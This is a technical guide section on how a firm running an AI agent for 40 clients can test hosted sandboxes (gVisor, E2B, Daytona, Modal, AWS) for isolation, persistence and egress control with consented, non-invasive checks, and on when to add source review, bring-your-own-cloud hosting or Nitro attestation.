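Once a provider has agreed in writing, the firm with 40 clients can test whether its own sandboxes behave as documented. The checks below use ordinary commands, accounts the firm owns, and random strings in place of client data. None involves trying to break out of a sandbox.

Each check needs a control, a second run in which it should find something, because a negative result is informative only if the check could have produced a positive one. For example, a test of blocked traffic also needs a sandbox with an open network, to show that the firm's server was running and would have recorded a connection.

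### Identify the mechanism

The quickest check is `uname -r`, which prints the kernel's version. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov took this and other readings inside products they had installed on their own server, which had 64 GiB of memory:

| Reading inside the sandbox | gVisor | E2B, self-hosted | Daytona, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel version | 4.19.0-gvisor | 6.1.158 | 6.8.0-100-generic, the same as the host's |
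| Processor model | "unknown" | A generic AMD name | The host's real model |
| Total memory | The host's 64 GiB | The sandbox's own 482 MiB | The host's 64 GiB |
| Hardware product name | The host's | Not the host's | The host's |
| Disk serial numbers | Unreadable | Unreadable | The host's |
| Entries in the device folder, `/dev` | 15 | 128 | 268 |

Hosted services should give similar kernel versions. Google Cloud shows `4.19.0-gvisor` as the output for a gVisor pod on a host running kernel 6.12.94+. E2B starts new sandboxes from saved ones, called templates. E2B's *How it works* lists kernel 6.1.158 for templates built since 27 November 2025 and 6.1.102 for older ones.

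In Daytona's default container, the firm would expect to see the host's kernel version, but it can't see the host to compare. An ending such as `-generic`, which Ubuntu uses for its standard kernel, suggests that the sandbox shares the host's kernel but doesn't prove it, because a virtual machine can run Ubuntu's kernel too.

The kernel version is also just a label that the kernel's developers choose. On gVisor's issue tracker, thundergolfer (2024) noted in *Update kernel version reported by uname -r* that gVisor had reported version 4.4.0 for more than five years. One user had concluded from this that they were running a Linux kernel from 2016. A gVisor contributor replied to another user that reporting a newer number would not change how gVisor behaves.

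**Boot messages.** `dmesg` prints the kernel's log. Under gVisor, the log opens with "Starting gVisor..." followed by jokes such as "Forking spaghetti code...". gVisor generates these messages each time a program requests them, so two runs in the same sandbox give different text. A real Linux kernel would print the same startup lines both times. Without gVisor, the command may fail with a permission error, which doesn't show whether the sandbox is a container or a virtual machine.

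**Virtual hardware.** On GKE, the file `/sys/class/dmi/id/product_name` contains `cloud-hypervisor` if the pod runs in one of Google's microVMs. Elsewhere, the file can name the host instead of the sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found the host's product name in both gVisor and Daytona's containers. On a server rented from AWS or Google, that name is "Amazon EC2" or "Google Compute Engine", so a buyer could wrongly conclude that the sandbox is a virtual machine when only the host is.

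The standard Linux tool for this job, `systemd-detect-virt`, has the opposite problem. According to Debian's manual page, it identifies only the innermost layer, so for a container inside a virtual machine it prints the name of the container system. Cloudflare gives each container its own virtual machine, so the tool could name the container there and omit the layer that provides the isolation. The `--vm` option makes it look for a virtual machine instead, but then it could also report the rented server beneath an ordinary container.

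**Processors and memory.** In a Daytona sandbox, `nproc` and `free` show the host's processors and memory, so someone who asked for two cores and saw 64 might think Daytona wasn't enforcing the limit. The actual processor limit is in `/sys/fs/cgroup/cpu.max`, which lists a quota and then a period. A quota of 200000 and a period of 100000 allow the sandbox two cores' worth of processor time. Seeing the host's total memory doesn't prove that the sandbox is a container, since gVisor showed the host's total too.

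Testing what the kernel can do gives better evidence than checking a name or number, because the result is harder to get wrong by accident. Modal's instructions for virtual-machine sandboxes include such a test, a short script that creates a 100 MB file, formats it as a disk, and mounts it as a folder. This works in Modal's virtual machines, but gVisor doesn't support it.

The firm should run the script on the same image under both runtimes. The script should succeed in the virtual machine and fail under gVisor. If it fails in both, the image may lack the formatting tool, and the firm has learned nothing about the runtime. Success identifies a virtual machine only because Modal has just two runtimes. At Daytona, success would be ambiguous, since a privileged container can often mount disk images too.

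E2B documents that its sandbox kernel lacks the `xt_owner` module, so firewall rules that depend on it fail with exit code 4. Many other kernels could also lack the module, so the failure is weak evidence that the firm's code is running in E2B's microVM. The result is more useful as a baseline, because a later change would suggest that E2B had changed the kernel.

If several of these readings match the documentation, the firm can be fairly confident that it is getting the class of sandbox it asked for. For Modal, the readings would match if one setting produced a version ending in `-gvisor`, joke boot messages and a failed mount, and the other setting produced none of the three.

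### Leave a marker and look for it later

The next check is whether anything passes from one session to another. The firm's program generates a random string for each sandbox and records it with the sandbox's ID and the time. It writes the string to files in the home folder, the temporary folder and any attached volume, and starts a harmless process with the string in its name. It then ends the sandbox, starts a new one, and searches the files and process list from inside the new sandbox for any recorded string.

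As a control, the search should also run in the original sandbox before that sandbox shuts down. If the search can't find the string there, it wouldn't find it in another sandbox either.

The right result in a later session depends on how the earlier one ended. Daytona's *Persistence* gives enough detail to write down the expected results in advance:

| What the firm does after leaving the marker | Daytona container | Daytona Linux virtual machine |
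|---|---|---|
| Stops the sandbox and starts it again | File remains, process gone | File remains, process gone |
| Pauses and resumes it | Not supported | File and process remain |
| Deletes it and starts one from a standard snapshot | Nothing remains | Nothing remains |
| Saves a snapshot of it and starts a new sandbox from that | File appears | File appears, and the process too if the snapshot included memory |
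| Deletes it and attaches the same volume to a new sandbox | File on the volume appears | File on the volume appears |

Finding a marker would contradict Daytona's documentation only in the "Nothing remains" row. In the other rows, a marker can still reveal a mistake at the firm. By default, Daytona stops an idle container after 15 minutes and pauses an idle virtual machine after 60, but deletes neither. If the firm's staff believed that idle sandboxes were deleted, finding a marker the next morning would show that they were wrong.

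This test can partly check AWS's claim, in *Use isolated sessions for agents*, that when an AgentCore Runtime session ends, AWS terminates the session's microVM and clears its memory. AWS's *Session management* makes the same claim for sessions of AgentCore's tools, so a Code Interpreter session should also have its own microVM. The firm needs a new session ID for each trial, because reusing the old one is meant to lead back to the old session.

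A clean result there is good evidence that files and processes don't carry over, but poor evidence that AWS cleared the memory. Linux normally fills memory with zeros before giving it to a program, so the search would find nothing even if AWS hadn't cleared it. The test also can't detect copies AWS keeps outside the sandbox. AWS lists a 30-day retention period for session data on the same page as its promise about memory, and the firm would have to ask AWS what that data includes.

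If a marker turns up where it shouldn't, the most likely cause is the firm's own program, which may have reused a sandbox or attached the wrong volume. The record of sandbox IDs should quickly show whether it did. If the program behaved correctly, the firm should save the IDs and times, stop testing and report the result to the provider.

### Try to connect two accounts

To test the separation between customers, the firm needs a second account, which it should open with the provider's knowledge. In account A, it starts a sandbox with a small web server whose only page contains a random string. A sandbox in account B then requests that page through the first sandbox's private address, and again through its public address without a token. Finally, the firm's own server uses account B's API key to request account A's sandbox by its ID.

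On Daytona, all three attempts should fail with default settings, because sandboxes don't share a network, a preview URL needs a token, and a key from one organization doesn't give access to another's resources. On Modal, the server should have no public address until the firm opens a port. On E2B, the private request should fail, but the public one should succeed unless the firm has turned public access off. A successful public request with that access on doesn't show that the boundary is broken, but it is a reason to change the setting and repeat the test.

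The control is a request that should succeed, such as one from A's own sandbox or one with a valid token. Many web servers accept connections only from their own machine by default, in which case every outside request would fail for a reason unrelated to isolation.

The private address can also produce a false alarm. Providers may give many sandboxes the same internal address because their networks are separate, so B's request could arrive back at B. The firm can tell which sandbox answered by running a server in each one that returns a different string. It should request only the addresses of its own two sandboxes and never scan a range, because a scan could reach other customers' sandboxes.

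The same test between two sandboxes in one account is at least as important for the firm, because its clients' sandboxes share an account. Any feature that links sandboxes should be off during the test, or at least set the way the firm sets it for its clients.

### Confirm that blocked traffic stays blocked

To test egress, the firm sets up a web server outside the provider's network and logs every request to it. Each trial requests a page with a new random name, so a request in the log can come from only one sandbox.

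The firm runs the trial three times. The test page's name should appear in the log when the network is open, but not when all traffic is blocked. The third trial, which resembles real use but is the easiest to skip, applies the firm's production allow list. The sandbox should get an answer from a site on the list, and the test page's name should again be missing from the log.

The log matters because what a program sees from inside a sandbox can be misleading. E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can check whether the destination is allowed, so a program inside the sandbox may see an open connection even though nothing reaches the destination. A test that counted open connections would report on every run that E2B's blocking had failed. E2B advises customers to look for a real response, such as a web server's status code.

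Several other details can change the result:

- On Daytona's Tiers 1 and 2, the organization's restrictions take precedence over a sandbox's own settings, according to Daytona. The control may fail there, and a blocked request may say nothing about the firm's allow list. The test belongs on the tier the firm will use for its clients.
- Modal's list of allowed domains lets through only encrypted web traffic on port 443. The firm should try an unencrypted page and another port too, and expect both to fail unless a separate list of addresses permits them. Modal records blocked connections in the sandbox's system output, which gives the firm a second record to compare with its own log.
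- If the firm narrows access during a session, Modal says it cuts any open connection that the new rules forbid. A long download that stops when the rules change would confirm this.
- At E2B, an allow rule overrides a deny rule for the same address. A test server that happens to be on both lists will stay reachable.
- The server should have an address of its own. If it sits behind a large content network that also carries an approved site, the sandbox may reach it through the exception for shared addresses that E2B documents.

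When an allow list contains a domain, E2B leaves a name server reachable, so a blocked sandbox that can still look up a website's address hasn't necessarily failed the test. The firm has to decide whether to accept this exception, and the lookups won't appear in the web log.

### How much a clean result proves

For a fixed setting, such as a firewall rule, one clean trial with a good control is almost as informative as a hundred. Repeating the test is more useful for finding intermittent faults, such as a cleanup step that occasionally fails.

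If each sandbox leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the short form, 3/*n*, to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication, for any *n* above 30. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%, because a higher true rate would produce 300 clean trials less than 5% of the time.

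The firm starts 600 sandboxes a day, or 219,000 a year. It could run the marker test in each one before the client's code starts, which gives these bounds:

| Clean trials | Time needed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Leaks a year that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Half a day | 1% | About 2,200 |
| 3,000 | 5 days | 0.1% | About 220 |
| 30,000 | 50 days | 0.01% | About 22 |
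| 657,000 | 3 years | 0.0005% | About 1 |

As the last column shows, after 50 days without a marker in the wrong place, the firm still couldn't rule out a leak every couple of weeks. To lower the bound to one leak a year, it would need three years of clean results from a service that probably changes every month. Such tests can catch frequent failures cheaply, but they can't show that rare ones don't happen.

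#### Trials that are not independent

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and sandboxes started together often aren't independent. Suppose a faulty setting affects one host in 50, and the provider places all 300 of the firm's trials on five hosts. The chance that none of the five has the fault is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. In that case, the firm would calculate a bound of 1% from what were effectively five trials. Spreading the trials over different days, regions and times of day helps, though the firm can't tell how many hosts it has reached.

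The firm needs many more trials if a leak can occur only when two of its sandboxes share a host. If 0.5% of pairs share a host and the leak shows up in all of those pairs, the firm needs to test about 600 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the leak shows up in only one in ten of the pairs that share a host, the firm needs to test about 6,000.

Starting many sandboxes at once produces pairs quickly. If the firm starts 25 in account A and 24 in account B, and each searches for every marker from the other account, it gets 600 pairs from 49 sandboxes. These pairs are far from independent. If the provider put all of A's sandboxes on one host, for example, most of the pairs would succeed or fail together. Repeating a smaller batch on many days is better.

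The 0.5% is an assumption, and the firm would rarely know the real figure. If the provider never puts two customers on one virtual machine, the figure for A and B might be zero, and clean pairs, however many, would not test what happens on a shared machine. The best solution is to ask the provider to place both test accounts on the same host for an afternoon.

Daytona may offer two shortcuts for finding sandboxes that share a host. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for Daytona's Ruby API client, lists a call that returns the runner for a given sandbox ID. The firm would have to ask Daytona whether ordinary customers can use this call on shared machines. If they can, it would show which pairs share a host. Daytona also offers linked sandboxes, which always run on the same host. Ten linked pairs provide as many pairs on a shared host as 2,000 random pairs would on average if each had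 a 0.5% chance of sharing one. However, linked sandboxes belong to one organization and share a network on purpose, so they can test only whether files and processes stay separate between the firm's own clients.

#### Comparing providers

The firm shouldn't choose between providers by comparing these bounds. If it runs 300 clean trials at E2B and 3,000 at Modal, E2B's bound is ten times higher only because the firm tested it less. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's tendency to overestimate risk also compounds when people combine several results. Adding the bounds from three tests at 1% each gives 3%, which is probably too high because all three true rates are unlikely to be at their bounds. The firm can instead run the same number of trials at both providers and, if both are clean, choose on other grounds.

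### What a sandbox can't show about its host

You can learn little about the host's security fixes from the kernel version inside a sandbox. E2B sets the guest kernel when the customer builds a template, and the customer has to rebuild the template to get a newer kernel. A sandbox running kernel 6.1.102 therefore has an old template, but the copy of Firecracker on the host could be a day old or a year old.

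The firm also can't tell from inside its sandboxes whether another customer's code is on the same host or which processor core that code is using, though it can sometimes work out where its own sandboxes run.

Clean trials also aren't useful for judging the risk of a deliberate attack. The 3/*n* rule applies to faults that occur at random while ordinary programs run. An attacker who has found a flaw can use it every time, even if ordinary programs would trigger it in only one sandbox out of 10,000. Even 657,000 clean marker tests wouldn't reveal a flaw that nobody had yet triggered.

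Finally, all these readings come from software the provider controls. Google Cloud tells customers not to trust anything reported from within a sandbox, because it could be defective or malicious, and to read the pod's runtime from the cluster's records instead. That helps customers who run their own cluster, but in a hosted service the provider controls those records too. A dishonest provider could make the sandbox report any kernel version, and gVisor's invented boot log shows how easy that is. Faking a difference in behavior, such as the failed mount, would take somewhat more effort. These checks are well suited to catching an honest provider's configuration mistakes, which are much more likely than fraud.

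### Run the checks on a schedule

A test shows how the service behaved on the day you ran it. On 28 April 2026, a code change made Modal apply customers' lists of allowed addresses too strictly, according to Pingoru's *Modal incident* (2026), a copy of Modal's status notice. The change blocked traffic that some sandbox functions needed, and Modal took 23 hours to resolve the problem. Customers could notice this error because it broke things they were using. If a similar change had made the lists too loose, only a test that tried to reach a blocked address would have revealed it.

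Changes can also improve a sandbox. A firm that last tested the Code Interpreter's Sandbox mode before AWS's April repair would now be too pessimistic about that mode's isolation.

The firm can put the checks into one program and run it at three levels:

| When | What to run | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every day, in each region and class the firm uses | Kernel version, boot messages and the mount test; one egress trial of each kind | Any difference from the saved results, or a failed control |
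| In every client sandbox, before the client's code runs | Search for old markers, then leave a new one | Any marker from another sandbox |
| Every month, and after a new software kit, template, account tier or region | Everything, including the two-account test | Any difference from the expected results |

The cost is small. At about $0.083 an hour for a small E2B sandbox, 300 one-minute trials cost around 42 cents.

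The firm will notice a change sooner if it tests more often. A change that opens the network to every sandbox will show up in the next day's egress trial. If a change makes 1% of sandboxes leak, the firm would need 15 days at 20 marker tests a day to have a 95% chance of catching it, or half a day at 600 tests a day.

Each result should include the date, region, sandbox class, template and SDK version, along with the exact output. Without these details, the firm can't tell a harmless change from a serious one. If E2B's kernel goes from 6.1.102 to 6.1.158 on the day the firm rebuilds its template, the change matches E2B's documented behavior. If `-gvisor` disappears from a Modal sandbox's version overnight and the mount test begins to succeed, Modal has probably moved the firm's sandboxes to the virtual machine. The new isolation may be no worse, but the firm's description of it is now wrong,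 and the firm should find out why the change happened before updating the saved results.

A lack of alerts may mean that the alerting is broken, so once a month the firm can start a test sandbox with its network open and tell the program to expect a blocked one. If nobody gets an alert, the previous month's clean egress results are very weak evidence that outbound traffic was blocked.

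## Obtain stronger evidence from source code, your own cloud account or attestation

Any check that the firm with 40 clients runs inside a hosted sandbox depends on software that the provider controls. To rely less on the provider's word, the firm can read the code behind the sandboxes, move the sandboxes into its own cloud account, or keep its data encrypted until a machine proves which software it has loaded. Reading the code takes a few days, while the other two options change how the firm runs its product.

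### Published source code

E2B publishes its runtime, the software that starts and manages its sandboxes, under the Apache-2.0 license, which lets anyone read, change and run the code. The company tells enterprise buyers that this means "a security team can read what it is approving".

An engineer at the firm wouldn't need to read all of the code. Two or three days are probably enough to answer specific questions, such as which version of Firecracker the build fetches, where the rule that blocks private network addresses is, whether any setting can override that rule, and what deleting a sandbox actually deletes. Searching for unknown flaws is a much bigger job for specialists.

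Outsiders can also use published code to prove a provider's claims wrong. Andronchik and Lokhmakov discovered Daytona's privileged containers and E2B's 399-day-old Firecracker build because they could install both products themselves. Nobody outside the company could do the same with a closed product, so holding such findings against only the open products is a little unfair.

Other sandbox software is public too. *Firecracker* and microsandbox's *open-source microVM sandboxes for AI agents* have the same license as E2B's runtime. Customers can run microsandbox themselves or rent it from its maker's cloud. gVisor is also open source, so the firm can read the code behind Modal's gVisor sandboxes, but not the unnamed software behind Modal's virtual machines. Daytona had open-source code online in May 2026. Companies sometimes change a license between releases, so the firm should read the license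 file in the exact version it plans to use and check whether that version contains Daytona's virtual machines or only its containers.

#### Why the hosted service may differ

Apache-2.0 doesn't require a company to publish its changes, so E2B's hosted service could run a modified version that isn't public. Some stricter licenses require anyone who offers a modified version over a network to share the changes, but a company that owns all the code isn't bound by its own license.

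Settings matter as much as code. An outsider can read the default Firecracker version, which self-hosting customers get unless they change it, but E2B itself may run a different one.

The firm can make a rough comparison by installing the public version and repeating its checks there. For example, both versions seem to use guest kernel 6.1.158, but this doesn't show which Firecracker version E2B's hosts run.

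A reproducible build would also let the firm check that E2B added nothing between its published source code and the program it distributes. Compiling the same source code twice often gives slightly different files, because the compiler may record the time or a folder name. In a reproducible build, the same source, tools and instructions always give exactly the same file. The firm could compile E2B's published code and compare the resulting file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) with the hash of the file E2B distributes. The firm would still need evidence that E2B's hosts run that program, which attestation provides.

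### Sandboxes in your own cloud account

With bring your own cloud (BYOC), the sandboxes run in the customer's account but the provider still operates them. E2B offers this to Enterprise customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. E2B's security page lists Azure as unsupported, but the BYOC guide, which seems newer, has setup instructions for it.

On AWS, E2B's process would work like this for the firm:

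1. The firm opens a dedicated AWS account, chooses a region, and gives E2B a role with permission to manage the account's resources.
2. E2B builds a cluster there from its own machine images. Orchestrators are the hosts that run sandboxes, and edge controllers route traffic to them. The cluster also has storage and a collector for logs and metrics.
3. E2B adds a project to the firm's E2B account, and the firm's program uses the same commands as before.
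4. When someone at client A asks a question, the program sends a "create" command to E2B's control plane. E2B relays it through an edge controller to an orchestrator, which starts a microVM.
5. The program sends client A's spreadsheet directly to the firm's cluster, bypassing E2B's cloud. Templates, snapshots and logs stay in the cluster's storage.

E2B says in its BYOC guide that only anonymized metrics, such as processor and memory use, are sent to its cloud. Its enterprise page also lists control-plane API traffic, which must be correct because the "create" command goes through E2B. The firm should ask what E2B stores from each command, because a programmer could easily put a client's name, or even a sales-system key, in a new sandbox's settings.

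#### What the firm can now see

The firm can check part of this claim itself, because AWS can log the address and size of every connection that leaves the cluster. Suppose the cluster sends E2B 10 kilobytes of metrics every ten seconds, or about 86 megabytes a day. If the firm's 600 daily spreadsheets average 5 megabytes each, copying them all to E2B would add 3,000 megabytes a day. An increase that large would be obvious in the log, but the copying of one small spreadsheet would not be.

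The hosts are also easier to inspect. The firm can see which machine image each host uses and when the host started. As the account's owner, it could copy a host's disk to look for the Firecracker version, though it should first check that its contract with E2B allows this. The account's audit log records what E2B does with its role, such as replacing a server, but not what programs do inside that server.

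The firm still has to trust E2B. E2B's role can change the machines, and its control plane can send commands to the orchestrators, so an attacker who took over E2B might reach the firm's sandboxes. The firm can revoke the role, but that leaves nobody operating the cluster. E2B is developing a "private cloud" version with the control plane inside the customer's network. Northflank says that Runloop's BYOC already puts the control plane in the customer's account, but Northflank is a competitor, so a buyer should confirm this with Runloop.

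Providers also mean different things by BYOC. Tensorlake's *Set up BYOC on AWS with VPC peering* describes a setup where the customer runs the sandbox hosts and Tensorlake runs the proxy that connects to them. The traffic never crosses the public internet, but it does pass through Tensorlake's proxy. A firm that chose BYOC to keep spreadsheets away from the provider would want Tensorlake's other version, which lets the customer run the proxy.

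#### BYOC, self-hosting and dedicated hosts

A customer who self-hosts owns the account and also operates the software. E2B's *The AI Agent Cloud* lists a free self-hosting package, E2B Embed, which runs the control plane, sandboxes and storage on one Linux machine. A dedicated host is a physical server reserved for one customer, whoever operates it.

| | Provider's shared cloud | Dedicated host at the provider | E2B's BYOC | E2B Embed, self-hosted |
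|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the cloud account | Provider | Provider | Firm | Firm |
| Who operates the hosts | Provider | Provider | E2B | Firm |
| Where the control plane runs | Provider's cloud | Usually the provider's cloud | E2B's cloud | Firm's machine |
| Other companies' sandboxes on the host | Possible | None | None | None |
| Other companies' virtual servers on the same physical machine | Possible | None | Possible | Possible |

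In BYOC, the firm's hosts are normally virtual servers, and the cloud platform may run other customers' virtual servers on the same physical machine. AWS's side-channel rules for customers' servers give the firm some protection from those neighbors. To avoid sharing hardware altogether, the firm would have to rent whole physical servers. According to microsandbox, Athena Intelligence self-hosts the open-source runtime on such servers (AWS "bare metal").

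Under any of these arrangements, client A's and client B's sandboxes can still run on the same orchestrator, so direct competitors would again need separate hosts or clusters.

With E2B's BYOC, the firm also has to decide how to encrypt stored snapshots, how long to keep them and which of its staff can open them. On the shared cloud, E2B handled the storage, and few people at the firm could have reached a snapshot without going through E2B's API. With BYOC, anyone with broad rights in the firm's AWS account may be able to copy one. The firm would also need its own audit evidence for that account, because E2B's SOC 2 report doesn't cover it.

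Under BYOC, E2B is probably still responsible for installing security fixes, because it says it operates the cluster. The contract should specify how soon E2B installs them. With Embed, the firm has to install them itself. It would know exactly which version it runs, but a small team that forgets to update could easily end up with weaker isolation than the hosted service provides.

If the firm's 600 daily sandboxes each run for ten minutes, only about four run at once on average, so one large machine could probably handle even the busy hours. But if that machine failed, all 40 clients would lose the assistant.

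E2B doesn't list a price for BYOC and asks buyers to call. The firm would also pay AWS for a minimum number of hosts that stay on even when idle. Suppose this adds $60,000 a year. Split among 40 clients, that is $1,500 each, but if only three want it, they would each have to pay $20,000. E2B's commands are the same in its own cloud and in the firm's account, so the firm could run those three clients in its account and leave the other 37 on E2B's cloud.

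### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware or the hypervisor, of what software a machine has loaded. The firm can make its data unreadable until a machine produces the right statement.

AWS Nitro Sandboxes offer this in their confidential mode, which a customer selects by writing `confidential-sandbox` instead of `isolated-sandbox` in a pod's settings. The isolated mode protects the server from the code in the sandbox. According to Cross, the confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the server's operator, so a cluster administrator cannot read an agent's memory or secrets.

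#### From measurement to key

AWS explains the mechanism in most detail for Nitro Enclaves, an older kind of locked-down virtual machine. Confidential sandboxes may use different measurements, so the firm should take their exact names from AWS's documentation for Nitro Sandboxes. The process in an enclave has four steps.

Attestation begins when the firm builds the image, the file with all the software the enclave will load. The build tool prints several measurements, which are hashes of parts of the image. AWS lists six measurements for each enclave, including one of the whole image, one of the certificate the firm used to sign it, and some that describe the server that launches the enclave. The firm writes the values it expects into the access policy of an encryption key held in KMS, Amazon's key management service.

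When the enclave starts, the platform measures what it loads. The enclave can then request an attestation document, which contains these measurements and a signature. Anjuna, which sells enclave software, explains that the hardware lets only genuine enclaves use the signing key and that anyone can check the signature with a public key from AWS.

The enclave sends the document to KMS with a decryption request. KMS verifies that the document came from a genuine enclave, then compares the measurements in the document with the key policy. If any required value differs, KMS refuses the request.

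If everything matches, KMS encrypts its answer with a public key from the attestation document, according to AWS, so only the enclave that requested the answer can read it. The server that carries the message handles only encrypted data.

For example, the firm stores an encrypted copy of client A's spreadsheet in S3. An administrator can download the copy but can't open it. A sandbox that has loaded the approved image can obtain the key, decrypt the spreadsheet in its own memory and analyze it there.

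Mistakes in the policy can undo this. AWS warns in *Cryptographic attestation* that enclaves in debug mode report all-zero measurements. If a programmer added zeros to the policy to get a test working, any debug enclave with access to the key would pass the check. If the policy required only the signing certificate, the firm wouldn't have to update it with each release, but an old image with a known flaw would also pass.

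#### What a match leaves open

Cross writes that the keys are released only when the hypervisor can prove exactly which code is running in the sandbox. That claim is too strong for an AI agent, because the measurements cover the image but not the Python that the model writes after the sandbox has started.

If generated code can request an attestation document, it gets one with approved measurements and can use it to ask for the firm's sales-system key. The firm should therefore give keys to a small program of its own in one confidential sandbox and run the generated code in another. The firm's program could fetch client A's sales figures and pass only those to the generated code, which would meet the firm's requirement that code can use a sales-system key but never read it.

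All 40 clients' sandboxes would also load the same image and so have the same image measurements. A policy that checked only those measurements would release client A's key to client B's sandbox. The policy for each client's key must therefore also require an AWS identity that only that client's sandboxes have. The firm's program has to assign those identities correctly, so attestation doesn't remove the risk of sending a client to the wrong sandbox.

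A match doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws, either, because an image with an exploitable bug produces the same measurement every time. It also provides no information about neighboring sandboxes, which may be running hostile code or trying to pick up data leaked through the processor.

Kubernetes also has a command for running programs inside a pod, and Cross doesn't specify whether it works in the confidential mode. If it does, an administrator might be able to use it to read the spreadsheet from inside the sandbox. The firm should get an answer from AWS before it promises clients that its staff can't see their data.

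Attestation may not secure the client's connection to the attested machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol meant to assure a client that it is talking to a genuine, unmodified machine. The researchers found that an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine without the client noticing. None of the seven methods they tested for tying the attestation evidence to the connection prevented this. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. An internet standards group is now adding formal verification to its work on the protocol.

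The KMS method looks less exposed, because only the machine described in the attestation document could read a diverted reply. But if the firm sent spreadsheets over an attested connection instead of storing them encrypted, it would need to check whether the problem applies.

#### Trust moves to AWS

AWS makes the hardware and hypervisor, signs the attestation document and runs KMS, the service that checks it, so attestation gives little assurance to a firm that doesn't trust AWS. AWS allows the firm to check documents with its own program instead, but the signature would still depend on AWS's key.

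In exchange, the firm relies on AWS, which has published more about its isolation than the specialists have. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes AWS's work to formally verify its hypervisor, which means proving mathematically that the code meets a written specification. Such a proof is better evidence than any number of passed tests because it covers every case the specification describes. It doesn't cover properties that AWS left out of the specification, so a buyer should ask what the proof includes and which types of server run the verified software. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) also presents independent validation of the system as part of AWS's case.

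According to Vaughan-Nichols, the confidential mode has no extra charge beyond the servers and related services. The main burden is engineering time, because the firm has to control everything that goes into its image and update the key policies whenever the image changes. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), Trail of Bits complained of thin documentation and immature tools for the older product. Its advice to minimize implicit trust when building an image applies here too, since an image's hash can match even if the image contains a malicious package.

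#### Do the specialists offer it?

As of early December 2026, E2B doesn't mention attestation on its security or enterprise pages. Buyers should ask the other specialists about it directly and evaluate their answers carefully.

Identity tokens are not attestation, though the two are easy to confuse. Modal offers these tokens, and E2B has a similar feature in private beta. The provider's own service issues them, so they show only which sandbox the provider says is making the request. Attestation rooted in hardware would show what software is on the host, and would be much harder for the provider to fake.

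A specialist could combine published code, BYOC and attestation using a feature introduced in September 2025 that lets a customer verify that a whole virtual server has loaded a particular image (AWS, 2025). If E2B published a reproducible build of its host image with the measurement it should produce, the firm could rebuild the image from source, get the same measurement, and have KMS withhold its keys from any host in its account that didn't match. The firm would then know which version of Firecracker its hosts had loaded without relying on E2B's word. E2B would have to rebuild its images, because they must be designed for attestation from the start, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, but a large customer could reasonably ask for this.

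### What the 40-client firm should choose

Most of the firm's data is ordinary sales figures, and for those a hosted service and a few days of reading its source code seem enough. A misrouted session or an open network is more likely to cause a leak than a secretly modified Firecracker, and BYOC and attestation do little to prevent either of the first two.

| Level of risk | What to use | What it adds |
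|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sales figures | Hosted service; read the published code | Answers that the documentation lacks, such as the default Firecracker version |
| A client forbids sharing hosts with strangers, or requires its data to stay in an account the firm controls | BYOC for that client | No other company's sandboxes on the host; hosts and logs that the firm can inspect |
| Two clients compete directly, and a leak between them would be ruinous | Separate clusters or hosts for each | A second boundary if code escapes a sandbox |
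| A client forbids any contact with the provider's control plane | Self-hosting, if the firm can staff it | No dependence on the provider's staff or service |
| Medical records or signing keys that even the firm's administrators must not read | Confidential mode, with a key for each client | Data that stays encrypted outside approved software |

Moving to the confidential mode would probably mean leaving E2B, at least for those clients, because the mode is part of AWS's product and E2B doesn't document support for it. The firm would then have to run a Kubernetes cluster or use Amazon's other container service. That is a lot of work for one client, but a hospital group might pay for it.

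Such a client could also hold the KMS key in its own AWS account and write the key's policy. The firm could then decrypt the records only in an image that the client had approved, and the client could withdraw access without asking the firm. The client would need someone able to review each new image, or it would approve whatever measurement the firm sent.
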